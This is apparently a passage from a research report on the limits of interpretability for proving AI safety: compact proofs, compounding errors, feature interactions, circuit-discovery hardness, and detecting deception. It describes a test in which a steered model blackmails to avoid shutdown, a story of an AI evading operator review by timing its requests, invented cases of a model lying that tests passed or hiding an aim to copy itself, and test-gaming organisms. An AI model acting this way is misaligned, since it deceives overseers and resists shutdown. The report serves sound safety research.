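The last two rows differ in how they combine effects that depend on the same number. Suppose one effect is most harmful when the last number is 5 and another when it is 60. Adding the two worst cases gives a limit for a situation that can't occur. The better method moves the average of one effect into the other before taking the worst cases, which doubles the proven accuracy with almost no extra computation.

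Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer aspects of the model to measure directly, which supports the idea that understanding shortens proofs. The researchers also compared models under the same proof strategy. When a strategy simplified the main attention calculation to a single pattern, they proved higher accuracy for the models that fitted this pattern more closely. But they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from the proofs, and they could shorten the part about copying only a little.

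*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations found by other methods. The 2024 study of networks that combine rearrangements used them this way and couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to short proofs is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention calculation in their models multiplies several matrices, and the product is very close to a single simple pattern, so simplifying the product causes little error. But when they simplified each matrix first and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof showed almost nothing about accuracy.

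Suppose 10,000 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of 0.001 to some output, either up or down. If the directions are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which every error points the same way and the total is 10. Ruling that out would require proving that the errors have no hidden pattern, and mathematicians are generally bad at proving that a pattern is absent. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why a network's errors don't build up.

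The center helped fund this work but concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It explained the same kind of model with a heuristic method that estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. These estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were, but a heuristic estimate could be wrong if the errors have a pattern.

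### What a perfect score would mean

A dictionary with the shortest possible description length would be the most efficient code for a layer's activations at a chosen level of error. Researchers couldn't be sure they had found it, because they can only compare the dictionaries they have trained. Even if they had found it, they would know nothing about the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct, or about what the rest of the network does with the code.

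Under surprise accounting, a perfect explanation would account for all the optimization behind a particular behavior. Its value for safety depends on which behavior someone chose to explain. For example, a perfect explanation of a model's average loss could leave out a backdoor that never affected the loss. The center hopes to deal with this by building the explanation during training, so that it would include how any backdoor arose.

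A short proof of 100% accuracy would establish a universal claim about every input in its scope. A proof of lower accuracy would not. The 95.3% lower bound allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't identify them. A proof also needs a mathematical definition of a right answer. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody has such a definition of "doesn't deceive the user". An estimate of how often a model does something catastrophic also needs a definition of catastrophe.

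Description length is the only one of the three measures that researchers can easily calculate for a large language model. For the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, with fewer than 300 active entries out of 34 million, the formula gives at most about 9,600 bits per token if each entry's strength takes 7 bits. That figure covers only one layer, and it means little unless researchers compare it with figures for other dictionaries that have the same reconstruction error.

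No one has applied the other two criteria to large language models. The compact proofs are for one-layer transformers and other small networks trained on mathematical tasks. The center's closest work on language models is Wu and Hilton's estimates of the probabilities of rare outputs. That work covered only transformers with one to four layers, and its methods still ran the model on samples.

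## Behavior that arises from combinations of understood parts

A developer who had a correct description of every feature would still have to work out what the features do together. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. At a billion combinations per second, a program could check all the pairs in about eight minutes, but the triples would take over five years, and groups of four would take over a million years.

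The usual reply is that most of these combinations never matter. Features for Korean grammar and knitting patterns are seldom active in the same text, and may not affect each other when they are. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, note that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku link features that were never active together in millions of tokens. But that is weak evidence about what happens when a request does activate such features together, as a request for a knitting pattern in Korean might.

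### How often parts interact

Two parts interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = effect of both − effect of the first − effect of the second

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the example of a film review that includes "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose "never" alone lowers a model's score for a positive review by 1 and "fails" alone lowers it by 2, but together they raise it by 2. Someone who knew only the separate effects would predict a change of −3, so the interaction is 2 − (−3) = 5.

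SPEX finds interactions among the words of an input by hiding different sets of words and recording how the model's output changes. A 100-word text has 75 million groups of five words, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter and uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to hide, so that each important group leaves a recognizable pattern in the results. This takes about 20,000 runs of the model for a 100-word text. SPEX can handle inputs of about 1,000 words, compared with around 20 for earlier methods.

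In one test, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. SPEX found that the combination of the two uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The model may have been answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the computation needed for the search to about a tenth by using a regularity they found in two tasks. When a group of words mattered, over 80% of the smaller groups made by dropping one word also mattered, so a program can build large groups up from small ones. About 200 terms were enough to explain an output. They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B by switching off different sets of heads, and found that interactions mattered more in later layers. ProxySHAP,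 a successor from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), calculates interaction scores more directly. But a list of interactions still needs interpreting, and according to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), researchers still find complex combinations of words hard to make sense of.

These results support the reply that few combinations matter, but mostly for combinations of words within a single input. The methods can miss effects that need many parts at once. If each word has a 50% chance of staying visible, an effect that requires 20 particular words to be visible together appears in about one run in a million.

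Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested directly whether the effects of dictionary entries add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active entries at one layer and ran 384 of the 65,536 possible combinations of keeping or removing each one. They used 256 of these runs to estimate each entry's separate effect, then predicted the other 128 by adding the effects up. Across three models and six simple tasks, the predicted ranking of the combinations had an average correlation of 0.978 with the real one. Including the effects of pairs of entries raised this to 0.996.

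Summing separate effects worked much less well for steering, where a feature's direction is added to the activations to change what the model does. With 16 steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B, the separate effects left 64% of the variation in the model's response to exam questions unexplained, and including the effects of every pair still left 39%. Removing entries probably keeps the activations close to ones the model normally produces, while adding many directions at once doesn't. The good results also come from a sample of only 384 of the 65,536 possible combinations. An effect that required all 16 entries would appear in just one combination, so the sample would almost certainly miss it.

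Some researchers build interactions into the dictionary. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for pairs and triples of entries, and reports that these terms capture more than how often the entries occur together. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a second model to correct an autoencoder's errors using the autoencoder's active entries. Simple sums of entries provided 95.5% of the correction and interactions provided 4.5%. But changing one interaction feature affected how formality and emotion combined in the language model's word choices, although the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.027).

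### How three paths produce an "E"

Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters that can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE. Three paths contribute to each token's score: a direct path from the current token and its position, the attention layer, and the MLP. After the token "IN", the model's most likely next token is "E", but the direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION".

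All three descriptions are correct, and none of them mentions "E". The following scores are invented, but they show how this can happen:

| Next token | Direct path | Attention | MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs | 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| ely | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| ATION | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

"E" gets the highest total because every path gives it a fairly high score. Researchers often describe a feature by the few tokens it promotes most, and here those descriptions would be too short to include the correct answer. Someone who had every path's score for every token could find the answer by adding up the scores.

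### Connections that training did not intend

Superposition creates connections between unrelated features. In the earlier triangle example, feature A lowers the reading for B, although this effect serves no purpose in the network. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

Overlaps between features are usually small, but many features are active at once. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 300 features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps with another feature have random signs, they change its reading by about 0.27. If all the overlaps have the same sign, the change is about 4.7, which is more than the feature itself would produce at strength 1. Ordinary text might never produce this alignment, but an attacker could search for an input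 that does. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that this interference is one cause of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail.

They think researchers can quite likely ignore interference weights when studying alignment, though they aren't fully convinced. In their view, the possibility of analyzing a whole model's mechanisms may depend on this. Ignoring them seems plausible if the worry is about goals or strategies that training has built into a model, but a claim about every possible input would have to include the interference.

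These weights are hard to remove from the analysis because they can be as large as useful ones. When Turner and colleagues wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs in their small model, its 2.9 million parameters became 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

They also estimated how much each weight affects the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and the weights with the most effect were nearly all helpful. But roughly half the weights in a random sample helped at least slightly. They estimated that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, which is still more than the original model has.

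A reader may learn little about what a feature does from even a large weight. One feature in this model is strongly active only on line breaks, yet its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount. Someone who examined only one of these paths would conclude that the feature tracks position.

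### Errors that pass from layer to layer

Descriptions of single layers are approximate, so when they are chained together, each one receives an approximate input from the one before. Suppose a feature switches on when its input exceeds 1. Its real input is 1.02, but the description of the previous layer gives 0.98. The feature is then off in the chained descriptions when it is on in the real network, and every later part that depends on it receives the wrong input.

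A simple formula gives the worst case. If a layer multiplies any error it receives by at most K, and its own description adds an error of at most ε, then

error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + ε

With ε = 0.01 and K = 1, the limit after 62 layers, the depth of Gemma 3 27B, is 0.62. With K = 1.2, it is about 4,000. Real errors are usually far below such limits because they partly cancel, but as with the compact proofs, a guarantee can't rely on this cancellation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that researchers who trace features through transcoders don't carry any limit on the transcoders' errors through to their conclusions.

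*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of replacing the activations at four layers of Pythia 1.4B with autoencoder outputs in the same run, so that later autoencoders receive activations that earlier ones have already changed. The loss rose by much less than the sum of the rises from replacing each layer alone, perhaps because the autoencoders lose some of the same information. The errors didn't compound in this case, but single-layer tests still predicted the combined result poorly.

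They then trained each later autoencoder only on the part of its layer's activations that a linear map couldn't predict from the previous selected layer. With at least 80 active entries per layer, the joint damage came much closer to the sum of the separate damages. This suggests that better dictionaries can make errors more predictable. But a full account of a model would need far more than four layers, and the 18-layer replacement in the circuit-tracing work often changed the model's predictions.

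### Procedures spread over many steps

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If an account of the model predicted each token correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would predict a whole 1,000-token answer correctly only 37% of the time. Many of the errors would be harmless, but some could change the meaning of the rest of the answer.

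A deeper problem is that the descriptions of a system's individual rules may not show how the system will behave, as an example with only three rules illustrates. Each step adds letters to the end of a string according to its first letter: *bc* for *a*, *a* for *b*, and *aaa* for *c*. It then deletes the first two letters, and the process repeats until only one letter is left. The string *aaa* becomes *abc*, *cbc*, *caaa* and then *aaaaa*. A string of 26 *a*'s shrinks to one letter without ever exceeding its original length, while a string of 27 grows to 4,616 letters before it shrinks to one.

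*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) showed that a language model can run a system of this general kind that can carry out any algorithm. The system has 1,857 rules, nearly all of which turn two symbols into one. With a suitable prompt and no randomness in choosing tokens, a Llama 4 model applied every rule correctly. A simple outside procedure gives the model the next two symbols and appends its answer to a string that can grow without limit.

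The researchers could check all 1,857 rules one by one, but they couldn't tell from the rules alone what the system would do with a particular string, because the string contains the program. No general method can even predict whether such a system will ever stop. Networks with random weights could also run the system, once the researchers had trained a code for translating its symbols. A list of what a network learned in training therefore can't include every procedure it might carry out. This result concerns what is possible in principle. Chatbots don't normally work through tables of symbols, but they follow instructions they read and plans they wrote earlier.

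A procedure can also be in a model's tools or in its interactions with other agents. If a model writes a program and runs it, a feature catalogue of the model doesn't describe the program. Or suppose two shops use AI agents to price the same book. One sets its price at 0.998 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper, and the other at 1.27 times its rival's, because it has better reviews. Each round multiplies the prices by about 1.27, so a $50 book costs over a million dollars after 42 rounds, even though neither agent has a rule for charging that much.

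### Predicting effects from connections

Composition often works well enough to be useful. A May 2026 post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* compares two features that both seem to represent green. They are active on similar text and promote similar tokens. When researchers asked a model for the color of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

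The two features have different effects because they connect to different features. The one that changed the answer connects to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for hex codes, which represent colors as numbers. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex code of green, and suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

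They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that most activates each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the tokens each feature promotes and its downstream connections. In a group of five, these scores correspond to average positions of 2.8 and 2.4 for the right feature.

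The method also helped in a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognizes this as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Only strengthening that feature led the model to blackmail. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and the gain in the ranking test is modest. The results are good evidence that connections can help researchers find an important feature, but ruling out a behavior would require far more reliable predictions.

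### What a rule for combining descriptions would need

For ACETYLCHOLINE, the rule is to add the three paths' scores. This works because the paths' outputs are only added together and each path has a score for every token. In a deeper model, later layers apply nonlinear functions to such sums. A general rule would have to turn descriptions of two parts into a description of the pair, including the size of each effect and the inputs for which it holds. Labels such as "green" or "promotes ATION" don't contain enough information for this.

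The rule would also have to use bounds on the errors of the separate descriptions to bound the error of the combined one, and that bound would have to stay small through dozens of layers. Nobody can examine every triple of a million features, so the rule would need a bound on how much all the unexamined combinations could together change the output. Ma and colleagues measure average errors on sampled combinations, which is useful for choosing steering directions but doesn't provide such a bound.

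To rule out behavior that develops over many steps, researchers would need to find a property that every step preserves. This is sometimes easy. None of the three letter rules writes a d, so a string of a's can never lead to one, however long the process runs. But some strings of a's grow beyond 1,000 letters, and reading the rules one at a time wouldn't reveal that. Many of the behaviors that worry developers are more like this growth, since a model could manipulate someone over a long conversation through replies that each look ordinary.

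## Computational hardness of finding and checking circuits

Even with an exact description of every neuron in a network and an exact rule for combining the descriptions, researchers would still have to work out whether any input leads to a forbidden output. For some networks, every known method of doing so takes far too long. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, has several results about this difficulty.

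### Easy to check, hard to solve

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. If a method takes n² steps, doubling n quadruples the work, whereas if it takes 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial, adding one to n doubles the work.

NP is the class of problems where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether any choice of true-or-false values makes a logical formula true. A computer can quickly check a proposed choice by putting it into the formula, but no known method always finds a satisfying choice quickly. With 300 variables, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ choices. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs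 to NP, as satisfiability does. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method.

Checking a universal claim such as "no input makes this network produce X" is a problem in the class coNP. Most researchers expect that some true claims of this kind have no short proof, which would limit what compact proofs can establish.

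Some hard problems become manageable if one aspect of them, k, stays small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows explosively only with k, such as 2ᵏ × n steps for an input of size n. With k = 10 and n = 1 million, that is about a billion steps, while a method that takes nᵏ steps would need 10⁶⁰.

### A formula written as a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input and output that satisfy given linear constraints. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. A small version has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and four conditions. Each condition has a neuron that equals 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds:

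| Condition | Neuron |
|---|---|
| a or b | ReLU(1 − a − b) |
| not a, or c | ReLU(a − c) |
| not b, or not c | ReLU(b + c − 1) |
| not a, or b | ReLU(a − b) |

An output neuron computes ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of these four. It outputs 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. Of the eight possible inputs, only a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 activates it. Adding a fifth condition, "a or c", rules out that input too, so the output is always 0.

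If the output neuron represented a forbidden behavior, the network would be safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A computer can quickly convert a long formula into a network, so a fast safety check that worked for every network would also solve satisfiability quickly. Every neuron in the example has a complete one-line description, and there is no superposition. A full catalogue of a network like this can still leave the safety question as hard as before.

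(The proof also has to cover inputs that can take any value from 0 to 1. For each input x, Katz and colleagues compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with a small ε, and require a result between 0 and ε. As written, this lets through x = 0.5, which gives 0. Requiring the result to equal ε leaves only x = 0 and x = 1, so the theorem survives.)

The same paper presents a method that can prove properties of some networks in practice. After guessing which ReLU neurons output zero, one is left with a linear problem that standard software solves easily. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of guesses, but Katz and colleagues wrote a program that guesses only when it has to and can often ignore many of the neurons. They used it on 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other things, they proved that a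 network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. The proof covers every input in a continuous range, though each input consists of only a few measurements, such as distance and speed.

### Comparing networks with simpler models

People often say that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tested this by comparing how hard it is to answer questions about each kind of model. In their example, an author whose paper was rejected by a journal's model might ask for the smallest change that would get it accepted. This question is NP-complete for MLPs but in P for perceptrons (linear models with no hidden layer) and for a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees.

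The author might also ask for the smallest set of the paper's features that guaranteed its rejection, whatever the other features were. This problem is in P for perceptrons, NP-complete for decision diagrams, and Σ₂-complete for MLPs. Σ₂ is the class of problems that involve deciding whether some choice works in every case. The MLP version would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

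No question was easier to answer for neural networks than for the simpler models, but the two simpler models had different strengths. Counting how many inputs a model accepts is in P for decision diagrams but intractable for perceptrons and MLPs. Barceló and colleagues also found questions that are harder to answer for deep networks than for shallow ones. They accept that computing time is only one measure of interpretability, and a person might still struggle with a decision tree that has a million branches.

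A safety claim has to cover every input, and this can make even a linear model hard to explain. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved that for linear models, selecting a set of features that determines the output on every input is harder than selecting one that determines it on a given input, assuming that P and NP differ. For example, a model might answer "yes" when at least two of three features are present. If an input has the first two, the answer is "yes" whether or not it has the third. But no two features are enough for every input, because when only one of them is present, the answer depends on the remaining feature.

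To check a set of features for one input, researchers can give all the other features their worst possible values and add up the weights. To check the set for all inputs, they have to find out whether any combination of values for the set brings the total close enough to the threshold for the other features to push it across. This resembles subset sum, the NP-complete problem of picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a target.

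### Questions about circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied this kind of analysis to the inside of a network. They treat a circuit as a subset of the neurons in an MLP. A sufficient circuit gives the same output as the whole network when researchers set all the other neurons to zero, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. A local circuit has to work only on specified inputs, and a global circuit on every possible input.

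| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Is there a minimal sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a necessary circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does removing some set of at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can any u neurons in a chosen group fail without changing the output? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
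| Which sufficient circuit, of any size, has a neuron known to be essential to it? | P | open |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | P | open |

Deciding whether a small sufficient circuit exists is hard even for a single input, because there are so many ways to choose neurons. Suppose someone wants to know whether a group of 1,000 people includes ten who all know one another. The proof turns this into a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other. A pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are. The output is active only if at least 45 pair neurons are, because ten people form 45 pairs. A sufficient circuit with at most 57 neurons (the input, ten people, 45 pairs and the output) exists only if ten people all know one another. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten.

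This network has four layers, one input, one output, and connection weights of 0 or 1, so keeping a network shallow or its weights simple doesn't make the problem easy. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small sufficient circuit stays hard even when the depth, the weights, the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the size of the circuit are all small at once. Formally, the problem is W[1]-hard, so it almost certainly isn't fixed-parameter tractable in any of these quantities.

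Under standard conjectures, several kinds of approximation are also hard. No fast method can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and fast methods can't guarantee a circuit within every percentage of the smallest size, however small the percentage. Nor can a fast method be right in all but a few cases, or right with high probability. These results don't by themselves rule out a fast method that guarantees a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

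### What fast searches find

The sixth question in the table can be answered quickly because it requires much less. Suppose a network has a million neurons, and researchers remove them in some fixed order. The output is right with all the neurons in place and wrong with none of them, so at some point removing one more neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one. Researchers can test the halfway point, then the middle of a half where the output changes from right to wrong, and keep halving. After about 20 tests, they have a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it can't work without. The search is this fast even though there are 2 to the power of one million possible circuits, so a huge number of candidates doesn't make a search hard by itself.

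Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, and it may contain any number of neurons that contribute nothing. They think a popular automated method, which goes through components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect, succeeds partly because it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would also explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

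*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a simple case where removing one part at a time misses a smaller circuit. A network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for inputs between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so the search keeps them all. But removing the first two together would leave x, which is what the whole network computes.

Researchers can answer some other hard questions quickly if they keep the questions small. For example, a group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, so a computer can remove each subset in turn and check whether the network's output on one input changes. Checking every input this way also requires the network to have few input neurons.

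### Circuits with proven guarantees

Most methods for finding circuits test them on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. They gave the full network and a proposed circuit the same input and had the verifier check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a chosen amount anywhere in the region. Starting from the full network, they removed a part only when the verifier proved that the remaining circuit would stay within that amount.

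The networks were very small. One had 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters and classified handwritten digits. Three others were convolutional image networks with 8, 48 and 72 filters, and the search treated each filter as a single part.

Each circuit for the digit network had to match its score for the correct digit to within 2 points. It had to do this for three images of the same digit and for all variations that changed no pixel by more than a set amount. The researchers compared the verified circuits with ones from a search that tested only the three images:

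| Largest change to a pixel | Neurons, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that held throughout | Neurons, verified search | Time, verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 12.6 | 46% | 14.5 | 11 minutes |
| 0.01 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| 0.05 | 12.6 | 0% | 28.8 | 28 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second. For small changes, a guarantee required only two or three extra neurons. But at 0.05 the verified circuits contained nearly the whole network, so they barely simplified it. Even that region includes only slight variations on three images, while a claim about a chatbot would have to cover every conversation.

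Other methods can handle language models because they don't prove anything about a whole region of inputs. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) estimates which neurons connect to which in time that grows with the square of the number of neurons per location, rather than exponentially. Polynomial running time makes the search practical, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit is the smallest or that it works on other inputs.

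### Hard in general, easy in particular

If P and NP differ, no method can be fast on every network, but particular networks may still be easy to check. Satisfiability solvers routinely solve industrial formulas with huge numbers of variables by exploiting the formulas' structure. Finding a small local sufficient circuit is NP-complete, so researchers can translate it into satisfiability and use the same solvers. They probably can't translate the global version efficiently, because it is Σ₂-complete.

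Trained networks may have helpful structure too. Researchers explained the modular-addition transformer using circles and cosines, although in principle it could have had no simple structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might be easier than the worst case, but think the experiments so far suggest otherwise, because circuits found by existing methods often fail. This seems too pessimistic. Those failures show that current methods are unreliable, which could be true even if better methods could analyze trained networks fairly easily.

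High redundancy in a network makes circuits easier to find but less useful as explanations. Many different circuits produce the same behavior, so a search finds one easily, but researchers have no clear reason to prefer that circuit's explanation over the others.

Worst cases matter more for universal claims because a single unchecked case could make the claim false. A search for forbidden inputs that succeeds half the time is very useful for finding problems, but when it fails, a forbidden input may still exist. An exhaustive verifier can prove that none exists, but only if it finishes. In Hadad and colleagues' main experiment on the digit network, about 1% of the robustness checks ran out of time. If a developer split a safety claim into a million checks and they timed out at the same rate, about 10,000 would remain unresolved, and any of them could hide a violation.

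Someone hiding a backdoor could also make the check hard on purpose by building a difficult formula into the trigger. A developer could respond by refusing to deploy any model whose check doesn't finish. This policy would avoid a false claim of safety, and a proof that did finish would be valid no matter how hard the general problem is, but the policy might rule out every capable model.

### Limits on what any program can decide

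In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Later results extended this to almost any question about what a program computes. These problems are undecidable, meaning that no general method can solve every case, however long it runs.

A fixed network with a limit on input length, by contrast, has finitely many possible inputs, and each run ends after a fixed number of layers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens. A computer could in principle try them all, so the question is decidable, though no computer could finish in practice. The question is also decidable for ReLU networks with continuous inputs, because the neurons have finitely many on-off combinations and each combination gives a linear problem.

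Undecidability returns if the network can use unlimited memory, as when Llama 4 applied its 1,857 rules to a string that could grow forever. Real computers have limited memory, but one gigabyte has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, which is too many to check in practice. A developer could make every run finite by capping the number of steps an AI agent takes. They could also try to prove that a particular agent never does something forbidden, since Turing's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program.

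## Whether deception and harmful intent appear as identifiable features

Even a fast verifier can check only for what researchers specify, and nobody knows which features or connections would make up an intention to mislead someone. Enumerative safety depends on researchers being able to recognize such an intention if it appears in the list of features.

### Four things a "deception" entry could track

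A catalogue entry labeled "deception" could correspond to any of these:

1. The concept of deception, which a model needs in order to discuss it.
2. The knowledge that a particular statement is false.
3. The intention to make someone believe something false.
4. A lasting hidden aim, which the model keeps from one conversation to the next.

They can occur separately, as these invented cases illustrate:

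| What the model does | Uses the concept | Knows a statement is false | Intends to mislead | Has a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes a news story about a fraud | yes | no | no | no |
| Writes a liar's lines for a play | yes | yes | no | no |
| Says a program passed its tests, knowing it failed, so that the user stops asking | perhaps | yes | yes | no |
| Praises a phone's battery so that the buyer won't ask about the cracked screen | perhaps | no | yes | no |
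| Answers a cooking question honestly while waiting for a chance to copy itself elsewhere | no | no | no | yes |

A safety check has to find intentions and hidden aims. Any capable model will have the concept of deception, which is why Elhage and colleagues wanted to rule out certain circuits rather than the feature. A model also has to know that a statement is false to do harmless work such as writing fiction. A detector of known falsehoods would miss the phone seller, who says nothing false. In the cooking example, nothing deceptive is happening yet, and the entry for the aim might have a label like "copying files".

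Words like "intend" and "believe" are hard to apply to a language model. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as having that belief. On this view, a model could intend to mislead people without having any single feature that represents the intention.

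### Deception with no part devoted to it

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that deception isn't a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving its operators would help an AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and a general problem solver is good at exploiting such facts. Soares illustrates this with a deliberately fanciful story about an AI that plans experiments for a biology lab and has been trained to cut off any thought that resembles deception.

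1. The AI notices that long lists of instructions cause delays. Human operators are reviewing the lists, but it can't think about this, because thinking about the review is a first step towards evading it.
2. It extrapolates from past delays and estimates a more than 1% chance that its next list will block the lab for 200 years. It starts looking for a way around the problem.
3. Its thoughts about the operators keep stopping. A general routine for unblocking stalled work tries something that has helped elsewhere, which is to translate the problem into an abstract graph.
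4. The filter against deceptive thoughts has never had to work on graphs. A search of the graph finds a solution: send a dozen small requests first, then send the long list on a particular weekday. In effect, the AI has found out when the operators check least carefully.

Each routine is useful for honest work, and an AI that couldn't look at a problem from a new angle would be much less capable. A catalogue might describe every routine correctly without containing an entry for deceiving the AI's operators.

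The story is a stronger argument against training a model to avoid certain thoughts than against reading its whole computation. The graph has nodes for the operators and numbers for how carefully each one checks, so someone who examined it could discover the plan. Soares thinks preventing such combinations would require understanding an AI's patterns of thought and how it recombines them. Complete reverse engineering is supposed to provide that understanding, but a list of separately described features wouldn't.

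The follow-up essay *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* gives a real example. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. The simulation paused after each mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and resume afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to recognize, they began speeding up at random, so some passed the test.

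These organisms had no thoughts to inspect, but a complete list of their mechanisms would have included the one that recognized the test. Later organisms needed only to change speed at random, which looks harmless out of context. Ofria solved the problem by making the ordinary environment delete any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors, so behaving differently during a test no longer helped.

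### Replies to Soares

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, commenting on a draft of the essay, thought that most people who want to make AI honest plan to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, rather than just penalize deceptive behavior. Xu also asked why the AI would get around its filter with a graph instead of something more mundane. Soares answered that some researchers at major labs seemed to think penalties might be enough. Training an AI to report on itself could also fail, because the AI might understand its own workings without caring about reporting them.

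Another reply is that the AI in the story has only a reflex against deception. An AI that wanted to be honest would use its intelligence to look for deception in its own plans, including plans it had translated into graphs. This seems right, but developers would need a way to produce that desire. If they penalize deception only when they notice it, they may teach the AI to avoid getting caught.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* suggests looking for a model's objectives instead of deceptive thoughts. Researchers would learn what objectives generally look like inside a network, identify a particular model's objective, and train the model towards a better one. This would target hidden aims directly, but it works only if objectives have a recognizable structure, which the essay presents as a hope and doesn't demonstrate.

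### Probes for strategic deception

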